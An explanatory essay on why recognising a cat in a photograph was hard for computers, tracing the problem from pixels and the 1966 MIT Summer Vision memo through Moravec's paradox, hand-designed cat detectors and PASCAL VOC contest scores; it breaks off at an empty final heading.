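# Why recognising a cat in a photograph was hard for computers, and how that difficulty served as a security test

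## What a photograph is to a computer

Image recognition is the branch of computer science that develops programs to work out what a photograph shows. One standard task is deciding whether a picture contains a cat. A small child can do this, but no program could do it reliably for about fifty years after the first attempts in the 1960s. Programs now do it routinely, and a current one takes about one millisecond per image, according to *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026).

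From the late 1990s, websites used this difficulty to keep out automated programs. They adopted CAPTCHAs, which are tests that a computer can set and mark, and that most people pass but current programs fail. Without such tests, according to the NSF, the American science funding agency, programs could open thousands of fake email accounts or buy up all the tickets to a concert. Many of the tests showed distorted words, and some showed photographs of cats.

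### Pixels and image variation

A digital image is a grid of small squares, called pixels, and a computer stores each pixel as numbers. A greyscale picture needs one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour picture needs three, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A colour picture 200 pixels wide and 200 high is stored as 200 × 200 × 3 = 120,000 numbers, and one 800 by 600 as 1.44 million. If the picture shows a cat on a sofa, nothing in the list of numbers marks where the cat ends and the sofa begins, so a program has to calculate from the numbers that the picture contains a cat.

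The numbers depend on many things besides the animal. The table shows an invented row of ten grey pixels that crosses a striped cat on a dark sofa, then the row after the cat has moved one pixel to the right, after the light has dropped by half, and after a dog with a plain coat has replaced the cat. The last column adds up the differences from the original row, pixel by pixel.

| Scene | Ten pixel values | Values changed | Total difference |
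|---|---|---|---|
| Striped cat | 40 40 90 150 90 150 90 150 40 40 | – | – |
| Same cat, one pixel to the right | 40 40 40 90 150 90 150 90 150 40 | 7 | 460 |
| Same cat, half the light | 20 20 45 75 45 75 45 75 20 20 | 10 | 440 |
| Plain dog in the cat's place | 40 40 120 120 120 120 120 120 40 40 | 6 | 180 |

By this measure, the dog matches the cat much better than the cat matches itself after a tiny movement. Turning the cat would make the match even worse, because a turn hides some of the fur and brings other parts into view, so the numbers change as well as their positions.

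Much the same is true of real photographs. Farhadi and Pratt show a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts blocked out, one tinted, and one shifted by a single pixel. All three copies are equally far from the original when a program compares pixels, although a person would barely notice the shift.

Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, measured how changes in lighting, viewpoint and expression affected photographs of 25 men, none of whom had glasses or a beard. They counted a man as missed if two pictures of him differed more from each other than one of them did from a picture of somebody else. Comparing the raw grey values missed all 25 men when the light moved from their left to their right, and again when the viewpoint moved by 34 degrees. A smile caused no misses, while closed eyes with an open mouth caused 15. People who learned faces from the same collection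 recognised them in new pictures more than 97 per cent of the time. This is a harder test than telling cats from dogs, because faces resemble one another more than cats resemble dogs. But the researchers also made it easier by lining up each man's eyes and nose before taking the picture, which people don't do when they photograph cats.

Image variation means changes in position, size, pose, lighting and background that alter the pixels but not what the object is. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, call it the core problem of object recognition, since a single object can produce an infinite number of different images. In their experiment, a simple model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing as the variation grew. Ten positions, ten sizes, ten poses, ten kinds of lighting and ten backgrounds can be combined into 100,000 pictures of one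 cat. Something may also stand in front of the object and leave only a few pixels of it visible (course notes, Seoul National University).

Cats also differ from one another. Stanford Engineering gives the example of dogs, where a program has to put everything from a Dachshund to a Great Dane in the same category.

A recogniser therefore has to ignore image variation and the differences between cats (*invariance*), while keeping the sometimes small differences that separate cats from dogs (*selectivity*). LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) illustrate this with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Photographs of two Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, on similar backgrounds, may be nearly identical.

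Invariance and selectivity are each easy to achieve alone. A program that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly invariant, and one that treats every changed pixel as a new object is perfectly selective. Combining the two is hard because a step that smooths away a shifted stripe can also smooth away the shape of a muzzle. The same conflict arises in the eye. *Learning selectivity and invariance through spatiotemporal Hebbian plasticity* (2014) points out that one face seen on the left and then on the right activates different receptors in the retina, while two different faces in the same place activate overlapping ones. The brain still identifies an object within about 100 milliseconds, according to experiments that *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* cites.

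### Why a written rule fails

Programmers normally solve a problem by writing down the steps. This works for sorting a list of numbers, but Farhadi and Pratt note that there is no obvious way to write down the steps for recognising a cat. Researchers first tried describing a cat's shape. In a 2015 talk (transcript on Digitalcast), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li illustrated this approach with a cat that has a round face, a chubby body, two pointed ears and a long tail. She then showed a cat that had curled up. The rule needs an extra clause for that cat, another for a cat stretched out, and another for a cat with only its back half in view.

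The deeper fault, which extra clauses do not fix, is that the rule relies on terms such as "pointed ears", which are not among the 120,000 numbers. Before a program can apply the rule it has to find the ears, and an ear varies in all the ways that a cat does. It looks like a triangle from the front and a sliver from the side, lies flat when the cat is angry, and has no visible outline on a black cat in front of a black coat. Roof gables and folded napkins are triangles too. A rule for ears would have to mention outlines, tips and fur, and each of those words would need a rule of its own. Whiskers are even harder to find, because in a picture of this size a whisker is often thinner than a pixel. Even a program that found ears and whiskers without error would still have to distinguish cats from foxes, which have both.

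### Features and classifiers

The chain of definitions has to end in something a program can calculate directly from pixels. A feature is a quantity that the program calculates this way and uses to make its decision, such as the strength of the edges in one direction. For the ten-pixel row, a useful feature is the number of places where two neighbouring pixels differ by 25 or more. This count is 2 for the dog and 7 for the cat, and it stays at 7 when the cat moves or the light is halved.

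A classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. With this feature, a one-line classifier is enough. It answers "cat" if the count is above 4 and "dog" otherwise. The feature removes the effects of the movement and the shade but keeps the difference between the two coats.

It also fails easily. With a quarter of the original light, the cat's count drops from 7 to 1. A plain black cat gets the same count as the dog, and a striped cushion gets the same count as the cat. The feature measures stripes, which happened to be a good guide to cats in these four pictures.

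More elaborate features have a milder form of the same weakness. Adini and colleagues tried 107 ways of processing their photographs before comparing them, including maps of edges and filters that respond to lines in one direction. Most of these still missed more than half of the men when the light changed sides. Filters for horizontal lines did best, missing five men out of 25. This is probably because eyes and mouths are horizontal. The researchers concluded that general-purpose processing was not enough and that a program would need information about faces.

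### Fitting a classifier to examples

A classifier can learn such knowledge from examples, without anyone writing it down. Each example is an image with a label, usually attached by a person, that gives the correct category. These examples make up the classifier's training set.

The simplest classifier of this type multiplies every pixel value by a number called a weight and adds up the results. Each category has its own weights, and the category with the highest total wins. Farhadi and Pratt work through a picture of just four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a constant of 1.1 on top, so the cat score is

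0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The weights for "dog" give 437.9, and the program answers "dog".

If the label was "cat", the program has to change its weights. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. Here the second pixel matters most because its value is so high: raising its weight from −0.5 to −0.4 adds 23.1 to the cat score. A large correction for one picture could spoil the answers for others, so the program averages the corrections for a few examples at a time and moves all the weights by a small amount. It repeats this until the average error over the training set stops falling. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, does not require anyone to define what an ear is.

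A good score on the training set is little evidence that a classifier will work on new photographs. The nearest-neighbour classifier stores all the training images and gives any new image the label of the stored one closest to it in pixel values. It is always right about its training images, since each is its own closest match. On new photographs it has the problem shown by the cat and the dog in the table. Storing more images does not solve this, because there are too many possible images to cover. Farhadi and Pratt calculate that even pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each either black or white, come in about 10<sup>308</sup> versions, and they put the number of elementary particles in the visible universe at 10<sup>97</sup>.

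Researchers therefore score a classifier on a test set of images that were not used in training. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Farhadi and Pratt tell their students to run the test only once, at the end. Anyone who keeps adjusting a program until its test score improves is in effect training on the test set, and the score no longer shows how well the program would do on new pictures.

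### Neural and convolutional networks

A classifier that takes a weighted sum of raw pixels has one set of weights per category, so it has in effect a single template for all cats, whether they face left or right. LeCun and colleagues state that no shallow classifier working on raw pixels could tell the Samoyed from the wolf and also put the two Samoyeds together. Such a classifier needs good features as input, and for decades engineers had to design those by hand.

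A neural network also gets its features from the training set. It consists of many small units in successive layers. Each unit forms a weighted sum *z* of the numbers from the layer below and passes it through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is max(0, *z*), which replaces negative results with zero. Without this function, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single weighted sum. The outputs of the inner layers serve as features for the layers above them.

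Training works as before, but the program also works backwards through the layers from the error in the final scores, using the chain rule of calculus to find how changing each weight would affect that error. Several groups independently discovered this method, called backpropagation, in the 1970s and 1980s.

If every unit in the first layer of an ordinary network of this kind is connected to the whole of a 200 by 200 colour image, each unit needs 120,000 weights, and the weights that detect an ear in the top left corner don't help detect one in the bottom right. A convolutional network instead applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights.

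The stripe counter above was a crude version of this. It made the same comparison all along the row and then combined the results, so the position of the stripes didn't matter. A convolutional network has many filters, whose weights come from training. A step called pooling combines their results over small patches rather than a whole row, typically by keeping only the strongest response in each patch, so the output barely changes if the image shifts by a pixel or two. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to particular arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and then to whole objects. In their example, one such network is given a photograph of a Samoyed and scores "Samoyed" at 16, "Papillon" (a small spaniel) at 5.7, and "white wolf" at 0.4.

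Convolutional networks were in commercial use long before they could recognise a cat in a photograph. By the late 1990s, a system built around one was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States. But writing on a cheque varies far less than a cat does, and filters and pooling alone handle little more than changes in position and small distortions. The network has to learn from its training set to tolerate shade, a curled-up pose or an unfamiliar breed. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights, set using hundreds of millions of labelled examples.

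## The MIT plan to build a vision system in the summer of 1966

Researchers in the 1960s had no large collections of labelled photographs, so they wrote their descriptions of objects by hand. The best-known plan of this kind is *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a memo that the mathematician Seymour Papert wrote on 7 July 1966 for the artificial intelligence group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Papert proposed that the group's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose the task partly because people could program its parts separately.

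### Goals and deadlines

The planned system would start by dividing a picture from an electronic camera into likely objects, likely background and areas that Papert called "chaos". It would then describe the shape and surface of each region. Papert expected these two steps to overlap, since a program can hardly separate an object from its background without examining shapes and surfaces. The final goal was to name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known objects.

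In July, the group would work with balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap. Every face would have a uniform colour or texture, and the background would be plain. In August, the group would move on to similar shapes with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands, or a cylindrical battery. Tools and cups would come after that. When Papert wrote the memo, the group had less than four weeks to meet the July target and about eight weeks for the whole programme.

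### One cylinder, stage by stage

Papert assigned the work to eleven people by name. The table shows what each part of the system would do with a cylinder that has a red top and a white side and stands on a dark tabletop a little below the camera.

| Stage | Assigned to | Result for the cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Measure surfaces | Speciner, with Gosper | Brightness through three colour filters, and texture |
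| Choose useful measurements | Simpson | Colour, which separates red, white and dark areas |
| Find regions | Sussman | One red region and one white region |
| Keep records | Lamport, Sussman | A list for each region, with its surface, size and neighbours |
| Trace boundaries | Sussman, with Greenblatt and Gosper | An ordered list of points around each region |
| Describe boundaries | White, Geffner, Simpson | Top: one smooth convex curve. Side: four segments |
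| Analyse shading and highlights | Benjamin, Speciner | Gradual darkening around the side |
| Name the object | Henneman, Guzman, Sussman | A match with the stored description of a cylinder |

The white region has a straight left edge, a bottom edge that bulges outwards, a straight right edge, and a top edge that bulges inwards where the red disc cuts into it. The stored description lists these as a line, a convex curve, a line and a concave curve, and adds that the two lines are parallel, as are the two curves. If a region matched this pattern, the system would run an action, which could change the region's list or run any other part of the system again.

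This description doesn't depend on the cylinder's size, colour or position in the picture, but changes in pose are harder to handle. From directly above, the cylinder appears as one round region, like a ball, and from exactly side-on it appears as a rectangle, like the face of a brick. The program would then need the shading to tell the cylinder from a ball or a brick, but shading also makes the regions harder to find, because a curved white surface is not equally bright all over.

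### The popular story

The usual version of these events appears in a caption to the xkcd web comic *Tasks*. In it, Marvin Minsky, who led the MIT group with Papert, told a couple of undergraduates to program a computer to identify objects in a scene and expected them to finish by the end of the summer.

In *50 years of computer vision*, the computer scientist Matthew Turk (2016) called the popular story only partly true. By Minsky's account, which Turk had heard in a class, the memo described one early project, not object recognition in general. The group put an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, in charge to bring in a fresh perspective. Turk also considers Larry Roberts's 1963 thesis on the machine perception of solid objects a better starting point for the field.

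The memo supports most of this correction. Sussman coordinated the meetings, ten other people had assignments, and the first objects were toy shapes on a plain background. But Minsky was defending his own group's judgement, and the popular story is right that the plan was optimistic. Papert did want the system to name objects, and he scheduled work on cups for August.

One of the eleven, Leslie Lamport, later became famous for his work on distributed computing. *Summer Vision Programs*, a memo, seems to document his share of the work. In a note on it, he says he remembers programming for the project but not writing the memo, which he considers of no technical interest.

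### What the laboratory had achieved by 1973

The group did build machines that could see blocks. MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968), a reprint of an article from the time, describes a camera, a mechanical arm and a computer that together recognised blocks of various sizes, sorted them and stacked them into towers.

Progress beyond this was slow. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, judged that most past attempts to analyse scenes by computer had been "rather fruitless". Almost all had cleaned up the picture, strengthened and extracted its edges and corners, grouped these into objects, then identified the objects. Mistakes at each stage carried over to the next. If five stages are each right 90 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the chain succeeds 59 per cent of the time. Papert's 1966 plan followed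 a similar order, although its rules for naming objects could run the earlier programs again.

Even finding edges was difficult. Arnold Griffith, a member of the group, measured the brightness along lines across a picture of three dull white cubes on a dark background. The brightness changed suddenly at the outer edges, but also at a highlight, a reflection of one cube in another, a crack, a spot of dirt and the borders of shadows. The real edges between two white faces often gave only a weak signal.

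Griffith therefore wrote a program that found some of the edges, guessed where others should be, and went back to the picture to check. It could look, for example, for a line parallel to one it had already found, or one that would complete a region. Checking for a line in a predicted place takes much less work than searching the whole picture for every possible line. But the guesses are good only if the objects have straight sides.

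Another program, Adolfo Guzman's SEE, worked out which regions belonged to the same object. Minsky and Papert (1971) explain in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that it relied on the types of corner in a line drawing. In a drawing of a cube with three visible faces, the faces meet in the middle at a corner called a FORK. SEE treats this as evidence that the faces belong together and links each pair. Each of the three inner edges runs from the FORK to the outline, where it ends in a corner called an ARROW. At each ARROW, SEE links the two faces on either side of the inner edge. Every pair of faces therefore ends up with two links, and SEE groups all three faces into one object. If another block partly hides the cube, a T-shaped corner appears where an edge of the cube disappears behind the block. SEE treats this type of corner as evidence against a link.

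With these rules and a few corrections, SEE correctly divided a drawing with thirteen regions into four blocks. But it made mistakes on some simple figures, could not give another answer if its first was wrong, and had no information about which shapes are common.

By early 1970 the group had connected SEE to a program that extracted lines from pictures, and to one by Patrick Winston that recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks. Winston's program also learned about structures from labelled examples. To teach it what an arch is, the researchers showed it an arch, then a block resting on two others that touched each other, and labelled this second structure as not an arch. The program added the condition that the supports must not touch. Another example taught it that the top piece did not have to be a brick. The examples consisted of blocks and the relations between them, which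 other programs had already extracted from the pixels.

In 1973 the laboratory asked ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, for more money. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) called their vision system the most powerful available for scenes of flat-sided objects. The system could still handle only objects with uniform, flat surfaces, which excluded two of the three shapes planned for July 1966, the ball and the cylinder.

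Much of the proposal concerned things that the 1966 memo had scheduled for August. One researcher planned to study bottles and cups by relating them to flat-sided approximations. Another, R. Woodham, wanted to build a robot that could pour coffee, starting with flat-sided cups and pots. The laboratory also hoped to build a machine that could find and replace a faulty part on an unfamiliar circuit board. The machine would have to handle curves, stripes, highlights and shadows. Minsky and Papert wrote that they would be surprised if any of their main goals took as long as three years.

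Some programs went beyond flat surfaces. Berthold Horn's program reconstructed the shape of a sphere from its shading, assuming that the sphere was one colour and the light came from a compact source. Lawrence Krakauer was using highlights to analyse a bowl of fruit. These methods were for finding surfaces and grouping parts, and neither could identify an animal.

### Why methods for blocks did not work on animals

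A program that looks for regions of uniform colour can find the faces of a plain block, because each face is one such region. On a tabby cat, the same program finds separate stripes.

Blocks also have straight edges that meet at definite corners. SEE relies on FORKs and ARROWs, and a cat has none that reveal its structure. A cat's outline is curved and blurred by fur, so a program cannot fill in a gap by extending a straight line. In their 1973 proposal, Minsky and Papert conceded that no line-finder based on a single idea could work in realistic settings.

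The third convenience was the vocabulary of shapes. Three lengths, three numbers for position and three for orientation describe a rectangular block completely. Minsky and Papert remarked that identifying simple blocks was often "too easy", because a few measurements defined them completely. A cat needs more numbers for the bend of its back and the position of its head, legs and tail, and another cat will have different proportions and fur. A longer list of shapes would not have solved this, for the same reasons that the written rule for a cat's ears failed.

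Programs built for natural scenes could have the opposite weakness. The roboticist Hans Moravec programmed the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, to avoid obstacles by tracking small patches with strong contrast in several directions. Moravec (1983) reports in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* that the Cart never failed to see a chair placed in front of it, but missed plain white cardboard shapes half the time. It usually tracked five to ten patches on a chair, but only two to four on the cardboard shapes it did detect. Avoiding obstacles was simpler than recognising them, since the Cart only had to locate a chair to drive around it, but it still took 10 to 15 minutes to advance one metre.

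### Moravec's observation

By the mid-1970s, programs could play chess at a good amateur level and do calculus better in many ways than most people trained in it. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) noted that the hardest abilities to automate were the ones people use most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense. This became known as Moravec's paradox. It is usually quoted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that it was easier to give computers an adult's skill at draughts than a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

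Moravec first blamed slow computers. He estimated that human vision performs the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole picture of a million points. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure to about 100,000 times because a program might not need to apply every operation to every part of a picture.

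John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, doubted this explanation. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he pointed out that by Moravec's figures a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. If computing power were the only obstacle, researchers should have been able to demonstrate a solution by waiting that long. He thought existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times more power, though he accepted that faster machines might be part of the shortest route.

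In 1988 Moravec added an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been developing perception and movement for up to a billion years, so the brain does both very well and without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels difficult because people are still bad at it. On this view, how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. This fits the experience of the MIT group, whose members could see a cup but couldn't write down how they did it.

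But the age of an ability does not show how hard it is to program. McCarthy had already remarked that evolution apparently spent most of its time on very simple organisms, and that engineers can use designs that evolution could not reach. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects more broadly, arguing that nobody has tested the supposed pattern on a fair sample of tasks. Measuring the brightness of a picture is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both. Researchers rarely mention such cases because they find them uninteresting.

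Narayanan also points out that the reasoning programs Moravec admired worked only in closed settings with fixed rules. MIT's vision programs were similarly limited, and recognised blocks long before they could recognise cups. How much a task can vary therefore seems a better guide to its difficulty than how long ago the ability evolved. Vision stopped being a standard example of the paradox after recognition programs improved sharply around 2012, although its evolutionary age had not changed.

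In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) recalled that good text-reading programs of the late 1980s used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. As computers became about ten times faster, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything they needed that way.

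## Cat detectors built from hand-designed features

By the 2000s, programs for recognising objects in photographs learned from labelled examples, but researchers still designed the features by hand. The classifier learned only which features to use and how much weight to give each one. Networks that learned their own features later replaced this approach, including one Google trained in 2012 that responded to cats.

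### Edges, patches and movable parts

Most hand-designed features started from edges. At each pixel, a program subtracts the value on the left from the value on the right, and the value above from the value below. The two differences give the strength and direction of any edge at that point. In the striped cat's row of pixels, which began 40, 40, 90, 150, the third pixel has neighbours of 40 and 150, so the horizontal difference is 110. If the pixels above and below are equal, the other difference is 0, and the program records a vertical edge with a strength of 110.

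The program then divides the picture into small squares, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and adds up the edge strengths for each direction within each square. These totals form an edge-direction histogram. A patch of striped fur might have totals of 900 for upright edges, 200 for level ones and 100 for each diagonal. If a stripe moves by a pixel inside the square, the totals hardly change. If the light drops by half, all four totals drop by half, but upright edges still make up 69 per cent of the sum, so the program uses each direction's share of the sum instead of its total.

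These histograms tolerate small shifts and changes in brightness, but not a cat that rolls over, because its vertical stripes become horizontal. They also fail when the cat moves to the other side of the picture, so the program slides a window across it and runs the classifier at every position and at many sizes. The pedestrian detector that Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005 worked this way, with a window of 64 by 128 pixels.

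Another approach discarded most information about position. According to *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, the dominant way to label whole photographs in 2007 was the "bag of visual words". A program takes many small patches from the training photographs, describes each by its edges, and sorts similar patches into a few hundred groups, or visual words. One group might contain striped fur and another dark round spots such as pupils. The program then assigns every patch of a new photograph to the nearest group and counts the patches in each, and the classifier uses only these counts.

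A curled-up cat and a stretched-out cat can have similar counts, which is useful, but so can two different objects made of similar pieces in different arrangements. In a 2007 contest, the five pictures that leading programs most often mistook for bicycles all showed birds on branches, probably because a small patch of thin branches looks like tubes and spokes. Many researchers therefore kept separate counts for different areas of the picture, which preserved a little of the layout.

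The deformable part model, by Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues, has a coarse template of edge histograms for the whole object and finer templates for its parts, which can move relative to the whole with a penalty. Suppose the template for a head scores 5 in its usual place and 9 a little higher up, where the penalty for moving is 2. The program then puts the head in the higher place and counts it as 7. This works well for a cat that lifts its head slightly, but badly for one that has tucked its head under its tail.

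### One photograph, from edges to a cat

Fleuret and Geman tried to deal with poses directly in *Stationary Features and Cat Detection* (2008). Their program looks for a cat's head and then for its belly.

Researchers who built face detectors had usually shifted, resized and rotated their training pictures until all the faces lined up. This does not work for cats, because rotating the picture until the body is level also rotates the head. Researchers could instead train a separate classifier for each pose, but that splits the training pictures among the classifiers. Fleuret and Geman had about 1,500 cats to train on, so sixteen poses would have left fewer than a hundred cats for each classifier. In a trial on cropped pictures, sixteen separate classifiers for head and belly positions did worse than four.

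They moved the features instead of the picture. A person marked every training cat with a circle around the head and a point on the belly. The program measured edges inside rectangles placed according to these marks, so a rectangle between head and belly tilted and stretched with the cat. One classifier could then learn from all the cats.

On a new greyscale photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, the program works as follows.

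1. At every pixel, 24 detectors look for edges. They cover four directions, changes from dark to light and from light to dark, and three scales. One more detector checks whether the area around the pixel has enough contrast to be worth examining.
2. The program goes through about 50,000 combinations of head position and head size, with radii from 25 to 200 pixels. For each one, it calculates the share of pixels with a certain type of edge in various rectangles, and compares rectangles with one another.
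3. A first classifier applies 2,500 simple tests to these features and adds up the weights of the tests that succeed. It rejects a position only if the total is very low, which removes obvious non-cats such as blank walls.
4. For each remaining head, the program tries up to about 500 belly positions, all within the range found in the training set. A second classifier with another 2,500 tests can now check whether head and body belong together, for example by comparing their grey levels.
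5. Several detections often overlap on the same animal, so the program keeps the one with the highest score and deletes its near-duplicates.

No single test reliably identifies a cat. One test might check whether upright edges make up more than 20 per cent of the high-contrast pixels in a rectangle over the left ear. If the rectangle has 200 such pixels and 60 of them lie on upright edges, the share is 30 per cent, and the test adds its weight, say 0.8, to the total.

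The early rejections save a lot of work. Trying every belly position with every head position would mean 25 million combinations per photograph. If one head position in a hundred survives the third step, 250,000 combinations are left.

Fleuret and Geman defined what counts as an edge, chose which kinds of rectangle to compare, and decided that a head and a belly are enough to describe a cat's pose. The training procedure selected the 2,500 tests for each classifier from large random samples of possible features, and set the thresholds and weights. It could not add a new kind of feature if edges and grey levels were not enough.

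### Detection rates and false alarms in 2008

The collection used for this program had 2,330 pictures containing 1,988 cats. The cat pictures came from RateMyKitten, a website for pet photographs, and most of the pictures without cats showed the insides of homes. Fleuret and Geman trained it on three quarters of the pictures and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten random divisions. They compared their program with a version whose head and belly detectors worked independently.

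| Share of cats found | False alarms per picture, independent detectors | False alarms per picture, joint search |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.84 | 5.85 |
| 70% | 1.35 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

False alarms fell by at least half when the detector used the head to guide its search for the belly. Even so, a detector set to find nine out of ten cats produced almost six false alarms per picture.

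The scoring was strict, however. A detection counted only if the head size, head position and belly position were all roughly right, and more than two thirds of the false alarms were on or very near a real cat. Many of these would not cause an error if the task were only to decide whether the picture contains a cat.

A more serious weakness appeared when Fleuret and Geman tried the program on 201 cat photographs from another collection, PASCAL VOC. It found 51 per cent of the cats with 0.9 false alarms per picture, more than seven times the false-alarm rate when it found a similar share of cats in its own collection. They call this performance "somewhat reduced", which seems to understate the drop.

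In *Cat Head Detection*, also from 2008, Zhang, Sun and Tang looked only for the head. They collected 10,000 cat photographs, mainly from Flickr, and marked nine points on each head: the eyes, the mouth and three points on each ear. They used 5,000 photographs for training, 2,000 for combining and adjusting the detectors, and 3,000 for testing. Most of the cats faced the camera.

Even cats' heads are hard to align, because the ratio of the distance between the ears to the distance between the eyes varies from cat to cat. When Zhang and colleagues aligned the heads by the ears and averaged them, the outline of the ears was clear but the face was blurred. Aligning them by the eyes made the face clear and blurred the ears. A compromise between the two alignments blurred both. The researchers therefore trained one detector for shape on heads aligned by the ears, and another for texture on heads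 aligned by the eyes.

Both detectors used features that compare the edges in two rectangles. If *A* and *B* are the total strengths of the edges in one direction, the feature is

(*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B*).

One feature divided the difference between the totals for two areas by their sum. Totals of 900 across the eyes and 300 in the area beside them give 0.5. Halving the light reduces the totals to 450 and 150, but the result is still 0.5. A related feature compared edges in two directions at right angles. For each detector, training selected useful comparisons from a pool of 200,000.

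A final classifier combined the two detectors' outputs. If only one detected a head, the program searched nearby for the place where the other responded most strongly, then classified the region using both responses. A cushion with two pointed corners might trigger the shape detector, but it would seldom have anything like eyes in the right place.

When each detector was set to make 100 false alarms over the whole test, the shape detector found 74 per cent of the heads, the texture detector 75 per cent, a detector trained on the compromise alignment 78 per cent, and the combination 92 per cent. When each was set to find 76 per cent of the heads, the combination made 20 false alarms and the other three made between 90 and 130.

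These results look far better than Fleuret and Geman's, but the task was easier. The program did not have to find a belly, and most of the faces were turned towards the camera. It would have missed a cat photographed from behind. The training set also contained over three times as many cats as theirs.

### Cats and cars in the PASCAL VOC contests

PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes) was an annual contest that ended in 2012. Researchers compared methods on the same photographs from Flickr, and the organisers withheld the correct answers for the test set. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes how the contest grew from four categories to twenty. The 2007 collection had 9,963 images with 24,640 labelled objects.

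The two main tasks were classification, in which a program had to say whether a photograph contained a cat, and detection, in which it also had to draw a box around each cat. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered. A box of the right size therefore failed if it was off to one side by a third of its width.

The organisers scored both tasks by average precision. The program ranks its answers from most to least confident, and its score is high if correct answers come first. Suppose a collection has two cats, and a program ranks a cat first, a dog second and the other cat third. Its answers are 100 per cent right up to the first cat and 67 per cent right up to the second, so its score is the average, about 83 per cent. A random ranking of the 2007 test photographs would have scored about 8 per cent for cats.

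The best scores for cats and cars, in per cent, were these.

| Task | Cats, 2007 | Cars, 2007 | Cats, 2012 | Cars, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 58.8 | about 78 | 89.3 | 86.8 |
| Detection | 24.0 | 43.2 | 53.6 | 49.3 |

Scores for cats were well below those for cars in 2007 and slightly above them by 2012. Between 2009 and 2012, the best classification score improved for every category, though not in every year. Better methods do not explain the whole rise since 2007, because the photographs changed, the organisers altered the scoring formula in 2010, and the number of training photographs with cats grew from 328 in 2008 to 1,080 in 2011.

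The 2007 detection results show that cats and cars needed different methods. Felzenszwalb's part model scored 34.6 on cars but only 9.8 on cats, while an entry that used visual words scored 12.0 on cars and 24.0 on cats. A car is rigid, and its wheels are always in the same places, so a template of its shape fits many photographs. A cat's outline changes whenever it moves, but the texture of its fur stays much the same. In 2008, a classifier that used colour and texture also did well against Asirra, a security test that asked users to pick out cats.

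Part of the score for cats came from how people photograph them. One entry in 2007 judged the photograph as a whole, without trying to locate objects, and always drew the same box in the middle, covering 51 per cent of the picture. It scored 20.8 on cats, close to the winning score, because people photograph their pets close up. Dogs appear in similar close-ups. Among pictures without a cat, the five that leading classifiers ranked highest for "cat" all contained dogs.

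Methods based on shape and methods based on texture still gave different results in 2012. The University of Amsterdam's entry divided the picture into regions, used them to propose boxes, and classified the boxes by their visual words. It had the best score for cats, 53.6, but scored 44.5 on cars. Oxford's entry, which started from the part model, had the best score for cars, 49.3, but scored 40.8 on cats. Flexible bodies were therefore a problem mainly for programs that relied on a fixed arrangement of parts.

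Everingham and colleagues also looked at which cats were found by the 57 detection programs entered since 2009. When the cat's face was clearly visible, an average of 96 per cent of the programs found it. This fell to 69 per cent for large cats in more varied poses, and to 42 per cent for cats that were sometimes partly hidden by another object or cut off by the edge of the picture. Only 18 per cent found cats that were small and rarely faced the camera, and no program found the cats in the last group.

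The programs were much better at detecting cats that appeared large in the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, Oxford's 2012 entry scored 0.76 on the largest tenth of cats and 0.01 on the smallest tenth. The leading programs also did better on cats that were partly outside the picture than on complete ones, perhaps because many of the incomplete cats were close-ups of faces.

Zhang and colleagues reported that their head detector scored much higher on the 2007 cats, with 36.4 after training on the contest's photographs and 63.2 after training on their larger collection. The second score is higher than the best of 2012. But the contest's boxes surround the whole animal, and a box around the head would rarely cover half of that area. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they matched head boxes to whole-body boxes, so their scores are hard to compare with the others.

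### A crude model with a high score

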